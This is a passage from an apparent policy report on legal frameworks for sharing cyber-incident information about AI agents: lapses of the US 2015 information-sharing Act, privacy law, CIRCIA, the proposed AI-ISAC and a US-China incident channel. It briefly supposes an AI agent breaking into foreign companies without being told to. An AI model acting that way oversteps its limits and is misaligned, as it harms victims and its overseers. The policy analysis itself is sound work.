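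Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) describes two extensions, the first to 30 January 2026 and the second to 30 September 2026. The law lapsed again for a few days before the second extension, which was signed on 3 February and applied retroactively.

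A stopgap funding law has since extended the Act again, until 11 December 2026 according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November.

It is unclear how much harm a third lapse would do. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the first lapse seemed to have little effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the law, and they can continue existing arrangements out of habit for a few weeks. A new agent exchange would be more vulnerable, because its members would have to commit for years to sharing evidence about their customers, and their lawyers would have good reason to ask what happens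 after 11 December.

### What a provider may inspect and disclose

US communications-privacy law treats the contents of a customer's machine differently from records about the customer. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer storage or computing to the public from voluntarily disclosing the contents of what customers store. In the example, the agent's transcript and the 40 gigabytes are contents, while the customer's name, addresses and connection times are records.

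A provider may voluntarily give records to a private company, but may voluntarily give them to a US government agency only if an exception applies. The exceptions include the customer's consent, an emergency with a danger of death or serious injury, and the protection of the provider's own rights or property. A warrant or similar order also allows disclosure. Without the 2015 Act, the provider could tell the Jakarta company who rented the machine, but would usually need a legal order before telling the FBI.

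The 2015 Act relaxes this for threat indicators. A customer's legal name may not count as one, since a name usually isn't needed to describe or block an attack. The safest course would be to share the address and the method at once, and the name when the authorities present an order for it.

In Europe, the GDPR applies whenever the data concerns an identifiable person. An employee's login is personal data and an IP address can be, but the logistics company's name is not. A cloud provider normally handles customers' personal data only on their documented instructions. If it starts searching that data for misbehaving agents on its own initiative, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis.

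The GDPR's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Checking connection logs for password attacks would meet that test much more easily than reading every customer's prompts. The preamble also recognises reporting possible crimes to the authorities as a legitimate interest. The provider would need a legal ground to send personal data to Indonesia, so it should leave employees' details out of its warning.

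The 2015 Act's privacy rule requires a company to remove, before sharing, any information that it knows to be about a specific person and not directly related to the threat, according to Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it’s too late?*. The word "knows" weakens this rule, because a company that sends a file without checking it may not know what it contains. The risk is high with agent transcripts, since a single transcript can contain hundreds of customers' emails.

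Even with these limits, the provider in the example could take most of the urgent steps within hours, without opening any customer's files. It could tell the logistics company, block the traffic if the contract allows, save its own logs, and send the Jakarta company the source address and the times. The privacy rules would be a much greater obstacle to sharing weak signals, which the proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange depends on, because that sharing would involve many customers who had done nothing wrong.

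### What only governments can supply

Companies can agree by contract not to sue each other, but they can't bind a customer or victim who never signed it or exempt themselves from antitrust law. The SAFE draft offers no immunity because an industry group can't grant it. CIRCIA would protect companies better because the statute keeps their reports out of evidence in court.

Governments can also create one office to receive reports, and that office could link the two halves of an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 November, CISA introduced a reporting form that describes attackers' methods in the standard terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. MeriTalk reports that this should help the agency connect incidents that seem unrelated. The form creates no new duty to report. In the EU, makers of digital products have had to use a single reporting platform since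 11 September, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The European Commission has also proposed one entry point for reports under several laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR.

Intelligence agencies have information about foreign attackers that companies cannot get. The response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks, is a recent example of companies and government sharing information with each other. Brown credits cooperation between companies, the FBI and other agencies with containing the attackers in the United States and passing information to 80 other countries. In an incident involving an AI agent, a government could tell a cloud provider that an address belongs to a known group, or confirm an attribution like Anthropic's in the GTG-1002 case. Classified intelligence would be less useful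 if the agent was acting without anyone directing it.

Only a law can make unwilling companies share information about incidents. The Atlantic Council notes that cloud providers don't comprehensively disclose flaws in their services when customers have nothing to fix, and that a company with no legal duty to report an incident can refuse to acknowledge it. CIRCIA would let CISA subpoena covered companies that fail to report. That power wouldn't help with a small foreign host that ignores attacks by its customers, unless the host's government cooperated.

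### The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI-related threats across critical infrastructure. Banks and other industries already have similar bodies. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI-ISAC, working with NIST's AI centre and the National Cyber Director.

In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues still described the AI-ISAC as a proposal. It is meant mainly for organisations that might be attacked. It would help a hospital learn about a new kind of agent attack, but connecting the hospital's report to a machine in a cloud would also require the host and the model provider to contribute. Inviting them would give the AI-ISAC much of the role that Mittelsteadt and colleagues want for their international exchange, though foreign companies might hesitate to join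 a body led by a US security department.

The Treasury Department's Gold Eagle clearinghouse is further along. It brings companies and agencies together to find and patch software flaws quickly, but it doesn't deal with attacks in progress. Industry groups told Congress that the clearinghouse depends on the 2015 Act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), so a lapse could hurt it too.

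### Sharing across borders

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. A company may be slow to contact a foreign government because it doesn't know which office to call or fears the consequences. Governments could agree on contact points, deadlines and protection for companies that report incidents.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the UK has committed to sharing such information only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). This protects sensitive reports from hostile states, but it excludes Indonesia, where the victim in the example is, as well as Mexico and Japan. The FortiGate attacker got into firewalls in more than 55 countries, so with a list of about 35 trusted countries, many victims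 would have to be warned some other way.

The United States and China have taken a small step toward sharing information about AI incidents. On 25 September 2026, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council confirmed it the next day as a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The passages on the channel don't define an incident, set a deadline or name the offices that would respond. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described it as a direct way for the two countries to notify each other of serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

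Its main use would probably be to prevent misunderstandings. If an American laboratory's agent broke into a Chinese power company without being told to, the company would see an attack from American addresses and might reasonably suspect the US government. A quick message with the agent's logs could help clear up that suspicion, but China might not believe it, because the US could give the same excuse for a deliberate attack. Records from a cloud provider that neither government controls might be more convincing, though few large providers are outside both countries.

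### Costs, duplicate reports and surveillance

In its 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that CIRCIA would cost industry about $1.4 billion and the government about $1.2 billion over 11 years. Critics feared that CISA would receive too many trivial reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). If one in ten of the 316,000 covered organisations sent one needless report a year, CISA would have about 87 more to read each day.

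A large cloud provider may have to report the same incident many times. If an agent broke into the provider's systems and took customers' personal data, the provider could have to report to CISA, an EU authority, the UK regulator and a data protection authority. A listed company must also inform investors through the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a cleared defence contractor has 72 hours to notify the Department of War, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes. Under CIRCIA, a report to another federal agency can count as the report to CISA if the two agencies have an agreement, which would remove some of the overlap within the United States.

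In the UK, Microsoft has asked the government to exempt data centres that only support an already regulated cloud service, so that their owners don't have to report twice. Lord Birt went further, proposing a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government has resisted, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Having two regulators examine the same outage is wasteful, but the worse problem for agent incidents at present is that they may not be reported to any regulator.

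The worry about surveillance is harder to answer. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the 2015 Act, has held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns. The US Government Accountability Office found that seven lead agencies had put the Act's privacy rules into practice. This is reassuring about the government's conduct, but it is weaker evidence about what companies send, especially if they begin sharing agent transcripts. A law could let providers share addresses, times and methods without a court order, but require one for the contents of a transcript. This would slow some investigations, but providers could still share clues like the hostname that linked Hugging Face's attackers to OpenAI.

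CISA may also be unable to handle the reports. In March 2026, the Atlantic Council wrote that the agency had no confirmed director and had gone through mass layoffs since January 2025. The government had also dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated a major breach of Microsoft's cloud email in 2023 and would have been a natural choice to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. A funding lapse delayed CISA's public meetings on the CIRCIA rule from the spring to June.
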